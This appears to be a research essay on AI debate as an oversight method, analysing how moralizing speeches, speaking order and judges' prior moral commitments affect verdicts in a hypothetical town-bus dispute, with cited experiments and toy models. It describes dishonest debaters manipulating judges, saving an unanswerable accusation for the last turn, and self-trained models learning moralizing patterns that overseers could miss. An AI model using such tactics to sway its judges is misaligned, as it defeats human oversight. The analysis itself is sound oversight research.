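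Giving both sides to the same model does not ensure that it argues them equally well. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models argued better for positions they already held, though only AI judges read those debates. In later experiments on scientific topics, Carro and colleagues also had panels of judges discuss their answers. In panels of similar judges, minorities that started with the correct belief switched to the wrong one more often than minorities that started with the wrong belief switched to the correct one, even when the correct minority was more confident. The researchers suggest that incorrect positions may be more persuasive under symmetric conditions. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, so the advantage may depend on the makeup of the panel. Neither study measured moralizing, and the panel discussions were between judges, not debaters.

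### The lost compromise

In their moralizing speeches about the bus, the two debaters take opposite sides on the main question, but both treat a six-month trial as indecent. A judge who hears both speeches has two moral reasons to reject the trial and none to accept it. Her verdict on the main question depends on how much stronger one appeal is than the other, but her willingness to compromise may depend on something closer to their combined strength. If so, two equally strong appeals that cancel out in her verdict would still make her less willing to accept the trial, and the stronger they both are, the larger this effect would be.

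No experiment seems to have measured people's willingness to compromise after they hear moralizing speeches from both sides. Kodapanakkal and colleagues found a small reduction, but with messages from only one side. With two speeches, the reductions might add up. The judge might instead accept one speech and reject the other, and be no less flexible than if she had heard only the one she accepted. She might also find both speeches overblown and like the trial more as a result.

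*When people hold morally-based attitudes* (Young, 2021) offers some hope that hearing both sides can make people more flexible, even when their views have a strong moral basis and are usually hard to change. But a two-sided message in this kind of research typically comes from one speaker, who acknowledges the other side's case before arguing against it. When both debaters moralize, each instead treats the other's case as shameful, so a judge can hear both answers defended without hearing either debater admit that the other has a point.

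When debaters condemn each other, the judge may also come to believe that the town is bitterly divided. *Attitude Moralization Within Polarized Contexts* found that people who saw more polarization in society held stronger moral convictions in all three of its experiments, although the link was barely statistically significant in the first. People with strong convictions may simply notice more division, so the link does not show that perceiving polarization causes conviction. The third experiment also found no support for the idea that people who perceived more polarization reacted more strongly to signs of one party harming another. There is therefore only weak evidence that a quarrel between debaters would strengthen a judge's moral convictions.

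Losing the trial would matter even if the judge chose the vans, because six months of service would show how long passengers really wait and give the council stronger evidence. In the model, a judge who gives evidence half its proper weight would return to being right 70% of the time if the evidence were twice as strong. Mutual moralizing may therefore make her worse at using the records she has and unwilling to collect better ones.

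Counting verdicts would not reveal this. Suppose 100 judges read the two moralizing speeches and 60 correctly choose the vans. Many of those 60 might now see any provision for bringing back the bus as a betrayal of disabled residents, and many of the other 40 might see a six-month trial of the vans as stranding nurses. After the verdict, an experimenter could ask every judge whether it would be acceptable for the council to run the vans for six months and then reconsider, and compare their answers with those of judges who read a plain debate.

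## Does the first speaker set the moral frame?

Two equally strong moral appeals may still affect a judge differently because she reads one of them first. Suppose the debater for the bus opens with its line about decent people not haggling. The judge may then treat the rest of the debate as a test of decency, and the debater for the vans must either reply on those terms or use some of its words to change them. But the debater for the vans reads the opening before replying, and if it also speaks last, nobody can answer it. Psychologists call an advantage from coming first a primacy effect and an advantage from coming last a recency effect. Experiments on AI debate have produced evidence of both.

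### Why the last speech may count for more

The best-known theory of order effects is the belief-adjustment model, which Hogarth and Einhorn set out in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). People start from what they currently believe and adjust it as each new piece of evidence arrives. In a simplified version, S is the judge's belief that the vans are better, from 0 to 1, and s is the strength of a new argument, also from 0 to 1:

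- An argument for the vans raises her belief to S + s(1 − S).
- An argument for the bus lowers it to S − sS.

A strong belief therefore has more room to fall and less room to rise than a weak one. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) call this a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

If the judge starts at 0.5 and each side makes one speech of strength 0.5, the side that speaks last wins. When the side arguing for the vans speaks first, her belief in the vans rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. When the side arguing for the bus speaks first, her belief in the vans falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. Order makes no difference when both speeches favour the same side. For example, two arguments for the vans with strengths of 0.5 and 0.2 raise her belief to 0.8 in either order.

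Experiments support this pattern. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency effects when pieces of evidence conflicted, and the effects were larger when the pieces were further apart in value. The effects persisted even after training to help participants understand the task. Professional experience may not remove them either, since *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) describes the same tendency in auditors.

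If the theory applies to moral appeals, escalation should make speaking last a bigger advantage. When the two speeches each have a strength of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the judge's final belief in the vans is 0.18 if their advocate speaks first and 0.82 if their advocate speaks last. Two debaters who both moralize as hard as they can may cancel each other out on average, but each verdict would depend heavily on who spoke last.

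In some cases, however, the theory favours the first speaker. A judge in AI debate usually gives one verdict at the end, and Hogarth and Einhorn expected a primacy effect when people judge this way after a short, simple series. People start from the first item and then adjust for all the rest at once. With complex material, Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to update as they went along, which again favours the last item. Six speeches about a bus timetable probably count as complex, but that is a matter of judgement.

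Chong and Druckman (2010) also found, in *Dynamic Public Opinion*, that competing political messages neutralized one another when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who processed the information more deliberately had more stable opinions and gave more weight to the earlier message. A judge who reads a whole debate in fifteen minutes has little time to forget the opening, so this reason for recency hardly applies to her. It could apply to a council that hears one side in March and the other in April.

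### How an opening could weaken the reply

The belief-adjustment calculation assumes that an argument is equally strong wherever it comes in the debate. A moral frame can undermine that assumption by changing what the next argument means. For example, after the line about decent people, the saving of a third may sound like an attempt to put a price on nurses.

In the example where the bus goes first, the moralizing speech lowers the judge's belief in the vans to 0.25, and a reply of strength 0.5 raises it to 0.625. If the opening cuts the reply's strength to about 0.33, the belief only returns to 0.5, and if it cuts it further, the bus wins. On these invented numbers, the vans still do better speaking second than first unless the opening frame cuts the reply's strength by more than two thirds, from 0.5 to below about 0.17.

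That condition is hard to meet, but a debater can meet it if the judge comes to see the opponent's main evidence as shameful. A practical opening could similarly discredit a moral argument. If the debater for the vans speaks first and persuades the judge that the question is how long passengers will wait, the judge may see a later speech about decency as an evasion.

### The order of the detective stories

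In the detective-story experiment, Liu and colleagues found a large advantage for the first speaker, even though the second speaker always had the last word. Judges identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%, though only 72 people judged these. Judges chose the manipulative side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second.

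The format may have made the opening unusually important. The judges had not read the story, so the first speaker introduced them to the people, the place and the missing object.

But these results do not separate the effect of order from the effect of the story. There were only four stories, and each had the same side speak first in every debate. The side accusing the culprit went first in the stories about the missing student and the necklace, and second in the other two. If the student and necklace stories were easier, judges would have been more accurate on them whatever the order.

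Readers of the website that originally published the stories could mark each suspect as guilty or innocent. Liu and colleagues report the vote totals, which give a rough check. The table compares them with the accuracy of the debate judges who explained their verdicts.

| Story | Side accusing the culprit spoke | Readers' votes calling the culprit guilty | Readers' votes calling the innocent suspect guilty | Debate judges who were right |
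|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing student | First | 82% | 34% | 72% |
| Necklace | First | 58% | 55% | 66% |
| Trophy | Second | 88% | 25% | 51% |
| Briefcase | Second | 66% | 48% | 29% |

Readers found the trophy story the clearest of the four and the necklace story the hardest, yet only about half the debate judges got the trophy story right, while two thirds solved the necklace story. So the stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first do not look easier in their original form, which makes a real order effect more plausible. The effect remains uncertain because readers saw the full story, while judges saw only the facts that the debaters chose. The debaters may have presented the case against the culprit badly in the trophy and briefcase debates.

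#### Manipulating from second place

A comparison that uses the same stories in the same order avoids the problem. The second speaker won 29% of the plain debates and 50% of those in which it used a manipulative style. The first speaker did no better with a manipulative style than with plain speech.

If moralizing worked the same way, the second speaker would have more to gain from it. The first speaker may already have won most of the judges it could, while the second needed something to overcome the opening. But each story had only one plain debate, so an unusually weak second side in one or two of those debates could produce much of the difference.

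The debating style closest to frame-setting was anchoring, in which a debater keeps returning to its opening facts. Anchoring moved verdicts an estimated 9.2 percentage points towards the debater who used it (95% confidence interval −2.4 to 20.4). That is about as much as the average style, so there is no sign that repeating an opening frame was especially powerful.

### When AI judges favoured the second speaker

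Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found the opposite result with an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their sequential debates, the two sides took turns, each giving three speeches of about 200 words.

Carro and colleagues ran 290 debates for each of the six possible pairings of their four models, two on each of 145 moral and opinion questions. If order made no difference, the second debater would win about 145 debates per pairing, and rarely more than about 162 (56%). The second debater won far more often than chance would explain in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers attribute this advantage to the second debater's extra opportunity to attack and to its final speech, which the first debater cannot answer.

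Their design offers another explanation. The opening debater also chose which position to defend, and the researchers had told it that the judge was a person likely to disagree with its usual view. In one example, the model put duty ahead of retribution, so the researchers described the judge as vindictive. Models often switched sides to please this judge. But the actual judge had no such personality and was told to be objective. The opener may therefore have chosen a position that suited an imaginary judge and left the more convincing position to its opponent.

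This could matter a great deal, because the judge tended to prefer the same position whoever defended it. Across the 12 sequential debates on a question, it chose its preferred position 86% of the time on average. Suppose the opener picked the judge's less preferred position in 70% of debates. The second debater would then win about 64% of all debates, or 187 out of 290, even if speaking second gave it no advantage. The researchers reversed which model opened each debate, but this did not remove the problem, because the new opener chose its position in the same way.

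Whether debaters write sequentially or simultaneously may also affect how evenly matched they are. GPT-4o did better in simultaneous debates, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did better in sequential ones.

### Models that follow the first opinion, and models that do not

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, provide the clearest evidence that speaking order can affect AI systems' moral judgments. They selected the 1,000 dilemmas that had most divided commenters on the Reddit forum where people ask who is in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then discussed who was to blame. The models chose from five verdicts, including that the writer was at fault and that nobody was, and stopped when they agreed or after four rounds.

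When GPT-4.1 and Claude answered simultaneously, seeing each other's answers only in the next round, they agreed immediately on 66% of dilemmas. When they took turns, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time if Claude went first, but only 40% of the time if GPT-4.1 did.

GPT-4.1 seems to have followed Claude's opening verdict, while Claude agreed with GPT-4.1 less often after seeing its verdict than when both answered independently. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated how much one earlier verdict in the same round changed the odds that a model would give the same verdict. The odds rose by a factor of 9.2 for GPT-4.1 and 5.2 for Gemini, but hardly changed for Claude (1.03). If GPT-4.1 would otherwise give a verdict 20% of the time, it would give it 70% of the time after one other model had done so. In further debates with DeepSeek-V3.2, an earlier verdict roughly halved the odds.

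GPT-4.1's tendency to keep its own verdict depended on the debate format. When the models answered simultaneously, it changed its initial verdict in only 0.6% to 3.1% of dilemmas, compared with 28% to 41% for the other two models. But it readily adopted another model's verdict when it had not yet given its own. Order also mattered with three models. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, the group cleared the writer of blame in over 70% of dilemmas, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

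Sachdeva and van Nuenen also tracked which of 48 values the models invoked. In the simultaneous debates, models that changed their verdicts often took up values their opponents had raised. Claude and Gemini adopted GPT-4.1's emphasis on personal autonomy and boundaries, while GPT-4.1 most often adopted empathy. Another model labeled the values, and its labels agreed only moderately with a human annotator's. Still, the pattern suggests that a model can adopt its opponent's moral terms along with its verdict.

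These were not debates in the AI-safety sense, because there was no separate judge and the models could agree with each other. A debater with a fixed side cannot adopt its opponent's verdict, however compliant it is. In the simultaneous format, the models changed their verdicts less and reached agreement less often when Sachdeva and van Nuenen told them to concentrate on convincing their opponents. The findings are more relevant to AI judges than to debaters. They suggest that replacing one judge model with another could strengthen, remove or reverse an order effect, although reading another model's verdict is different from reading a debater's speech.

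### What could explain the disagreement

Human judges favoured the first speaker, while an AI judge favoured the second. The last word alone cannot explain this difference, and neither can the number of speeches, because in both experiments each side made three speeches and the second speaker went last. The length of the speeches might have contributed.

A better candidate is how much the judge knew before the debate. The detective-story judges depended on the debaters for every fact, so the first speaker could shape their idea of the case. Claude 3.5 Haiku read the question and both positions in advance, and its consistent preferences suggest that it often leaned one way already. If knowing the dispute beforehand limits the first speaker's influence, an opening about decency should have more effect on an outsider who has never heard of the evening bus than on a councillor who has studied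 the ridership records for months.

Whether the question has a factual answer may also matter. In a detective story, the judge can form a theory of what happened and then interpret later clues to fit it. In a dispute about values, the final speaker can change which consideration seems most important without disputing any facts. A moralized practical dispute has both features, so it's hard to say which result applies. The bus debate, for example, depends on facts about waiting times, but the moralizing changes which of those facts seem relevant.

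Human and AI judges may also read differently. People read a debate in sequence and may stop looking for reasons once they have formed a view, whereas a language model can draw on the whole transcript when it writes its verdict. But both experiments have a design problem that could have produced much of the result. To separate these explanations, researchers could give human and AI judges the same debates, have each side speak first in half of them, and assign positions without regard to speaking order. Adding a moralizing speech at the start of some debates and the end of others would show where it does the most harm.

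### The bus debate in both orders

Suppose the debater for the bus opens by accusing the council of abandoning its cleaners and nurses, then says that decent people do not haggle. The honest debater, who must argue for the vans, can reply in three ways.

The debater for the vans can accept the moral frame: "Nobody should leave a nurse stranded. The vans would collect her from the hospital door about fifteen minutes after she called, and they would reach disabled residents who cannot walk to the bus stop." This addresses the judge's concern and gives her something to check. But the debate is now about who abandons whom, and the debater for the bus has more vivid material on that subject. That debater can answer that waiting fifteen minutes alone in the dark is exactly what abandonment means. The cost saving and the six-month trial are no longer being discussed, and the next reply may have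 to be harsher to compete.

The second speaker can contest the frame by exposing it. This defends the judge's right to compare the options, and it is the only reply that directly protects the trial. But the speaker has to repeat the charge of indecency to reject it, and a judge who was moved by the nurses may think the speaker is objecting to compassion.

The second speaker can also ignore the frame and go straight to the ridership records, the price and the promised wait. This saves words, and it works well if the judge thought the opening was overblown. If she did not, ignoring the frame may look like conceding it, and talking about a lower price may confirm what the opponent said about haggling.

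The best reply probably combines the first two. The debater for the vans can agree that getting the nurses home matters while denying that it is indecent to ask which service does it better. This works only when the facts relevant to that value favour the honest side. If the vans were much cheaper but slightly slower, accepting the frame would mean arguing where the opponent's evidence is strongest, and the debater would have to defend a small delay as worth the large saving.

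If the honest debater opens instead, it can define the question before anyone moralizes: "The council needs to know whether the vans would get night-shift workers home as reliably as the bus, and at what cost. It can find out with a six-month trial." The debater for the bus then has to explain why the judge should care about something else. But in an alternating debate, the debater who goes second also speaks last, so the debater for the bus can save the line about decent people for its final speech. That would resemble the "back-stab" that the critic learned in Wells and colleagues' experiment.

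The honest debater then has to choose its reply before it has seen the attack. It can use its last turn to warn that the opponent may call the trial indecent, and explain why that would be a mistake. If the opponent had no such plan, the honest debater has wasted words and has itself introduced the moral frame. If it gives no warning, the judge may hear the accusation and reach her verdict without hearing a response.

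A model in self-play speaks first in some debates and second in others, so it may learn different habits for different points in a debate. With judges like those in the detective-story experiment, it might learn to frame the debate in moral terms when it speaks first and to attack harder when it speaks second. With a judge who gives most weight to the final speech, it might argue calmly for two turns and moralize in the third. An overseer who measured only the average amount of moralizing in a transcript would miss these patterns.

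## What happens when judges already hold a moral side?

Some judges see the evening bus as a moral matter before either debater speaks. One councillor may have defended the service for twenty years and think a decent town runs it whatever it costs. Another may think it is wrong to spend taxpayers' money on empty seats. An overseer could choose one of them as the judge or put both on a panel, and debaters trained to win would learn different habits in each case.

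### One committed judge

Suppose the only judge has a moral conviction that the town should keep its buses. We can add a term for her prior belief to the log-odds model of two opposed appeals. If her commitment subtracts 1.5 from the log-odds of her choosing the vans (an invented figure, like those that follow), she has a 34% chance of choosing them before anyone moralizes, compared with 70% for an uncommitted judge.

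The debater for the bus now says that decent people do not haggle. If that lowers the vans' log-odds by another 1, their chance falls to 16%. The debater for the vans could reply that it is immoral to waste public money on an empty bus, but this judge may take that as an attack on something she values. If the reply lowers the log-odds by a further 0.5, the vans' chance falls to 10%. The debater could instead appeal on behalf of disabled residents who cannot reach the bus stop, which draws on values the judge already holds. If that raises the log-odds by 1, the vans' chance returns to 34%.

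Both debaters may moralize, but a judge who already holds a moral side rewards only the moralizing that matches her values. A model in self-play that argues both sides before her would therefore learn what she considers sacred and how to appeal to it for either answer.

A committed judge is probably also better at recognizing moralizing in speeches against the bus than in speeches for it, whereas the small game about escalation used a single recognition rate for both debaters. The bus debater can then moralize with little risk, while its opponent is likely to be caught. Accusations of manipulation would be treated just as unevenly, because she will readily believe them about the debater for the vans but want proof about the debater for the bus.

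### Uneven scrutiny

Psychologists call this habit biased assimilation. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 48 undergraduates who supported or opposed capital punishment two studies of whether it deters murder. One appeared to confirm what the student believed and the other to contradict it. The researchers had invented both studies, which let them match the two. Ditto et al. (2018) explain in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* that researchers use such designs to make two pieces of information as alike as possible except for the side they favour. If people still rate them differently, a difference in quality is unlikely to be the reason.

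Both groups thought the study that agreed with them was better, and both ended up more convinced of their original view. The experiment is fairly close to a moralized practical dispute, because deterrence is a factual question about a policy that many people judge in moral terms.

Later work supports the finding that people scrutinize evidence unevenly more firmly than the finding that their views become more extreme. *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) reports four follow-up studies that found substantial biased assimilation of essays on two controversial issues. The studies also found polarization on capital punishment, but measured it by people's own reports of how their attitudes had changed. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) distinguishes people who move from a moderate view to an extreme one from people who start out neutral and form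 an opinion. Only the first change is genuine polarization, which the study found to be real but infrequent.

A judge in AI debate can reach a worse verdict without becoming more extreme if she accepts the arguments for her own side at face value and picks apart the others. Lord and colleagues proposed that people evaluate arguments this way, and Edwards and Smith (1996) set out to test it. In the bus debate, she might ask whether the operators can keep their promise of a fifteen-minute wait, but never ask how often the bus itself runs late.

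Uneven scrutiny can be reasonable, however. In *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (2016), Benoît and Dubra argue that unbiased people can also move further apart after seeing the same mixed studies. A councillor who has watched two van operators break their promises has good reason to doubt a third. But if she dismisses the operators' figures, an overseer cannot tell from her verdict alone whether she is drawing on experience or protecting a conviction.

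### Arguments in the judge's own moral terms

If moral appeals that match the judge's values win, a debater's best move is to recast its case in those values, but people are bad at this. In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) asked 93 American liberals to write a short argument that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, with a chance at a $50 bonus if they succeeded. Only 9% of the arguments drew on loyalty, authority or purity, which conservatives endorse more strongly than liberals do, while 74% drew on liberal values such as fairness. In about a third (34%), the writer contradicted conservative values, for example by telling readers that their religion should play no part in the country's laws.

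Arguments were more persuasive when they were recast to fit the audience's own values. Conservatives found the case for same-sex marriage more persuasive when it rested on values they endorsed more strongly than fairness and equality, according to Stanford News (2015). Feinberg and Willer found the same pattern when they argued for national health insurance to conservatives, and for military spending and an official language to liberals. Their analysis suggests that a recast message persuades by making the position seem more consistent with the reader's values.

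Voelkel and Feinberg extended this to the 2016 presidential election in *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*. Conservatives who read an attack on Donald Trump based on loyalty supported him less than those who read one based on fairness. Liberals who read an attack on Hillary Clinton based on fairness supported her less than those who read one based on loyalty. Each experiment had nearly 400 participants. The result is notable because partisans' views of candidates are often rigid.

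Comparing a matching message with a mismatched one doesn't show whether the first gains votes or the second loses them. In *Green and Good?*, only the mismatch made a difference. By contrast, Feinberg and Willer cite their earlier experiment, in which conservatives supported environmental laws more after a message about purity than after one about harm or a neutral control. They also mention another team's work, which found an effect only among conservatives, and not in every study. The distinction hardly matters for a debater, because either effect is a reason to drop the language of waste in front of a judge who loves buses.

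Feinberg and Willer suspect that advocates' own convictions make it hard for them to argue from someone else's. An AI debater may not have this difficulty. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the models that switched sides to please the judge did so in both consultancy and debate. Models that switch sides this easily should also be able to adopt the judge's moral vocabulary.

When both debaters can recast their arguments to suit the judge's moral views, this could help or harm the bus debate. Each would claim to be defending stranded nurses and disabled residents, and the judge might reasonably ask which service gets more of them home, a factual question that the honest debater should welcome. But if neither debater mentions the saving of a third because this judge dislikes talk of money, she will decide without a consideration that matters to everyone else in the town. The debaters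 might also start competing over who would betray the vulnerable, which would escalate the moralizing within a single moral vocabulary. The experiments on recast arguments cannot show which of these would happen, because nobody answered the messages.

### Can debate correct a mistaken judge?

Two experiments on AI debate have recruited human judges based on their prior beliefs. Those beliefs were factual rather than moral, so the experiments can show only whether debate overcomes a milder kind of mistaken belief.

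In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judges could question them. In others, the judges consulted a single AI adviser that was wrong half the time.

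Debate raised the accuracy of mainstream judges from 64.2% to 71.1%, while the single adviser lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. Sceptical judges improved with both methods, from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with the adviser. The 4.7-point difference in their final accuracy was not statistically significant.

The adviser did most of its harm by persuading judges to abandon correct answers. When judges started out right and the adviser argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges were still right at the end only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Across all sessions, mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of adviser sessions and 8.6% of debates. Having an opponent therefore protected judges from persuasive falsehoods, as proponents of AI debate predict.

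Debate was less effective at correcting mistakes that judges held firmly. It corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers judges had given with low confidence, 50.0% of those with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those with strong confidence. The single adviser corrected 41.9% of the strong-confidence mistakes, though the difference could be due to chance. If moral conviction works like confidence, debate will help wavering judges more than committed ones.

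Neither group in this experiment was really committed to the wrong side. The sceptics began almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so a person's general outlook on the pandemic was a poor predictor of whether they would misjudge a particular claim. For example, a mainstream judge who believes in masks may wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. The debaters relied mainly on conflicting evidence and rarely used stories or appeals to empathy, so the judges saw little that resembled moralizing.

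Carro and colleagues (October 2026) came closer to testing judges who start on the wrong side. They collected 507 human judgments across five experiments on little-known science, such as whether anyone has built a working quantum computer. In 92 of these judgments, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. Among those 92 judges, the 47 who began with a correct general belief about the topic went from 61.7% to 70.2% accuracy on the specific question, while the 45 who began with a mistaken belief went from 20.0% to 44.4%.

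In all, 19 judges switched from a wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. Most of the gain came from people who started out mistaken, although they also had the most room to improve. Neither group's gain was statistically significant on its own after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Even after the debate, the group that started out mistaken was right slightly less than half the time.

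Carro and colleagues chose topics on which people would have weak prior beliefs. They explain that politically divisive questions often have no objectively correct answer to score judges against, and they plan to study those questions separately. Few people would feel less decent for changing their minds about the state of quantum computing, but someone who has built an identity around defending the evening bus has much more to lose. The debaters in this experiment also were not trying to make judges feel that changing their minds would betray anyone.

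### AI judges with an assigned belief

Because the model judges already had most of the scientific knowledge, Carro and colleagues assigned them beliefs. They instructed each model to answer as if it held either the correct or the mistaken general belief, but to change its answer if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The table shows the accuracy of single judges before and after a debate, with the human judges for comparison.

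| Judge | Correct prior belief | Mistaken prior belief |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 further towards whichever side they started on. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate whether they started with the correct or the mistaken belief, though with the mistaken one they were still wrong most of the time. The pattern for Claude was clearer when three copies read the same debate before discussing it. Accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.1% for copies with the correct belief and fell from 10.9% to 3.9% for copies with the mistaken one. The same divergence appeared in all seven sets of panel experiments,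 but only 4 of the 14 individual shifts remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

With a single adviser, Claude moved the opposite way. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when its prior belief was correct and rose from 11% to 21% when it was mistaken, apparently because Claude deferred to the adviser in both cases. A debate always includes an advocate for the judge's own side, who gives the judge new reasons not to change its mind. People who argue for AI debate tend to overlook this drawback of symmetry. If the judge is already committed to the bus, the second debater may expose the first one's moralizing, but the first also answers every doubt the second has raised.

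This may reflect instruction-following rather than belief. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions conflicted, and a model told to speak from a perspective may have kept doing so. Smaller open models were also swayed by the order of the arguments. With the correct belief, Gemma-3-4B rose from 77.0% to 94.8% when the argument for the right answer came first, and fell to 29.3% when it came second.

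Using confidence to screen out biased judges' verdicts helped with human judges but would not have helped with Claude. People who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% of human judges overall. Claude's confidence followed its assigned belief. Copies with a mistaken belief were less confident when they got the answer right than when they got it wrong, so filtering by confidence would have tended to keep their wrong verdicts and discard their right ones. Moral conviction could cause the same problem in people, since it tends to come with certainty, but nobody has tested this in AI debate.

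AI judges were no less accurate when both debaters could tailor their speeches to them, which is reassuring. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas that matched their human participants, including each person's views on COVID-19, and in some debates they described the judge to the debaters. Judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters had this description and 77.3% when they did not. However, the debaters had not been trained with rewards for winning, and a persona's opinion of vaccines is a poor substitute for a value the judge would be ashamed to trade away.

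### A panel split between opposed commitments

On a split panel, the same appeal wins some votes and loses others. Suppose half the judges are committed to public transport and half think wasting taxpayers' money is wrong. In the model, the first group starts 1.5 points below an uncommitted judge and the second starts 1.5 points above. After a plain debate, 34% of the first group and 91% of the second vote for the vans, which is 63% overall.

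The debater for the bus then moralizes. Its line about decent people moves the first group 1 point towards the bus and annoys the second group enough to move them 1 point away. Support for the vans falls to 16% in the first group and rises to 97% in the second, for 56% overall. The appeal pleased and offended equal numbers of judges by equal amounts, but the bus still gained votes overall because nearly everyone offended was already voting for the vans.

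If the debater for the vans denounced waste instead and divided the judges in the same way, the result would again be 56%, and that debater would have hurt its own side. In this model, dividing the panel evenly always brings the vote closer to a tie, so it helps whoever would lose a plain debate. When the evidence has any influence, that is usually the dishonest debater. The honest debater therefore has a reason to avoid moralizing, which it would not have in front of a single sympathetic judge. It also has a reason to look for arguments that both groups can accept, such as proposing a trial to show what the vans cost and how quickly they arrive.

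The harm from moralizing depends on the size of the panel. If an overseer picks three judges at random from this population and follows the majority, the verdict is right 69% of the time after a plain debate and 59% after a moralizing one. With 101 judges, those rates rise to more than 99% and about 90%. A large enough panel can therefore offset the effect of a divisive appeal, as long as the appeal repels judges as strongly as it attracts them. A larger panel does not protect the verdict if most of the judges share one moral commitment.

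A debater can also try to avoid the trade-off by appealing to both groups in one speech, mentioning the nurses for one and the taxpayers for the other. But everyone reads the same transcript, so the opponent can point out that the two appeals conflict.

### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues tested several ways of combining judges' answers. For voting, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority answer. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people.

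Much of that gain came from the debate rather than the vote. In the experiment where people later discussed the question, individual judges reached 63.0% after the debate, about the same as the majority vote. Voting also could not overcome a mistake that most of a group shared. Groups in which most members began with the correct belief rose from 66.7% to 83.3%, while groups in which most began with the mistaken one rose from 19.4% to only 41.7%. For an overseer worried about moral commitments, who the judges are would therefore matter more than how their votes are counted.

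Talking it over afterwards did not help people either. Groups of two to four judges were right 63.0% of the time before discussion and 62.2% after, but their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 on a 100-point scale. People who deliberated with two AI models improved from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance.

In panels of three Claude copies, discussion partly undid the divergence the debate had caused. Accuracy fell from 97.1% to 84.7% for copies with the correct belief and rose from 3.9% to 15.3% for those with the mistaken one. The copies seem to have followed the majority. A copy that disagreed with the rest of its panel changed its answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a copy in the majority. When panels had to agree, copies in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time and those in the majority 5.1%, and the panels' accuracy dropped from 49.0%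 to 44.0%.

Panels that mixed different models and demographic personas did better. With seven judges, discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven Claude copies fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding judges without adding variety made no reliable difference. The mixed panels varied both models and personas, so it is unclear which of the two helped. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels.

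These results are hard to apply to a moral split. In a dispute about quantum computers, one faction on the panel is wrong, and discussion succeeds if that faction gives way. The councillor who cherishes the bus and the one who hates waste may both be right about what they value, and the panel needs them to agree on waiting times without either giving up a principle. Their convictions may also make them harder to persuade than a language model. Only about 4% of the Claude panels that had to agree failed to do so. A panel of people who each believe the other side is indecent might fail far more often, or might agree only because the minority was tired of being called heartless.

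## Which debate rules could favour exposure over escalation?

An overseer may have little choice of judges but can always change the rules of the debate. A rule can reduce what a debater gains from unnoticed moralizing, help more judges notice it, or penalize the debater for it whatever the judge decides. The small game about escalation shows how much the first kind of rule helps.

In the original game, a debater who moralized alone gained 15 percentage points if no judge noticed and lost 10 if every judge did. Suppose a new rule cuts the gain to 5 points and leaves the loss at 10. The honest debater's chance of winning becomes:

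| | Dishonest debater stays on the merits | Dishonest debater moralizes |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest debater stays on the merits** | 0.70 | 0.65 + 0.15q |
| **Honest debater moralizes** | 0.75 − 0.15q | 0.60 |

Against a plain opponent, the dishonest debater now moralizes only if the honest debater's chance of winning, 0.65 + 0.15q, is below 0.70. The recognition rate needed to keep both debaters arguing on the merits therefore falls from 60% to about 33%. The honest debater never gains by moralizing back, because it wins at least 65% of debates by exposing the tactic and 60% when both sides moralize. At the 30% recognition rate from the detective-story experiment, the dishonest debater would still moralize, but the honest one would win 69.5% of debates instead of 62.5%.

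These numbers are invented. Nobody seems to have tested a rule against moralizing in AI debate. Much of the evidence comes from mock trials, which are experiments where people read or watch a court case and then give a verdict.

### Turns and replies

An overseer could run every debate twice, changing the judge and reversing the speaking order the second time. On average, neither side would then gain an advantage from opening with a moral frame or closing with an accusation the other side has no turn to answer.

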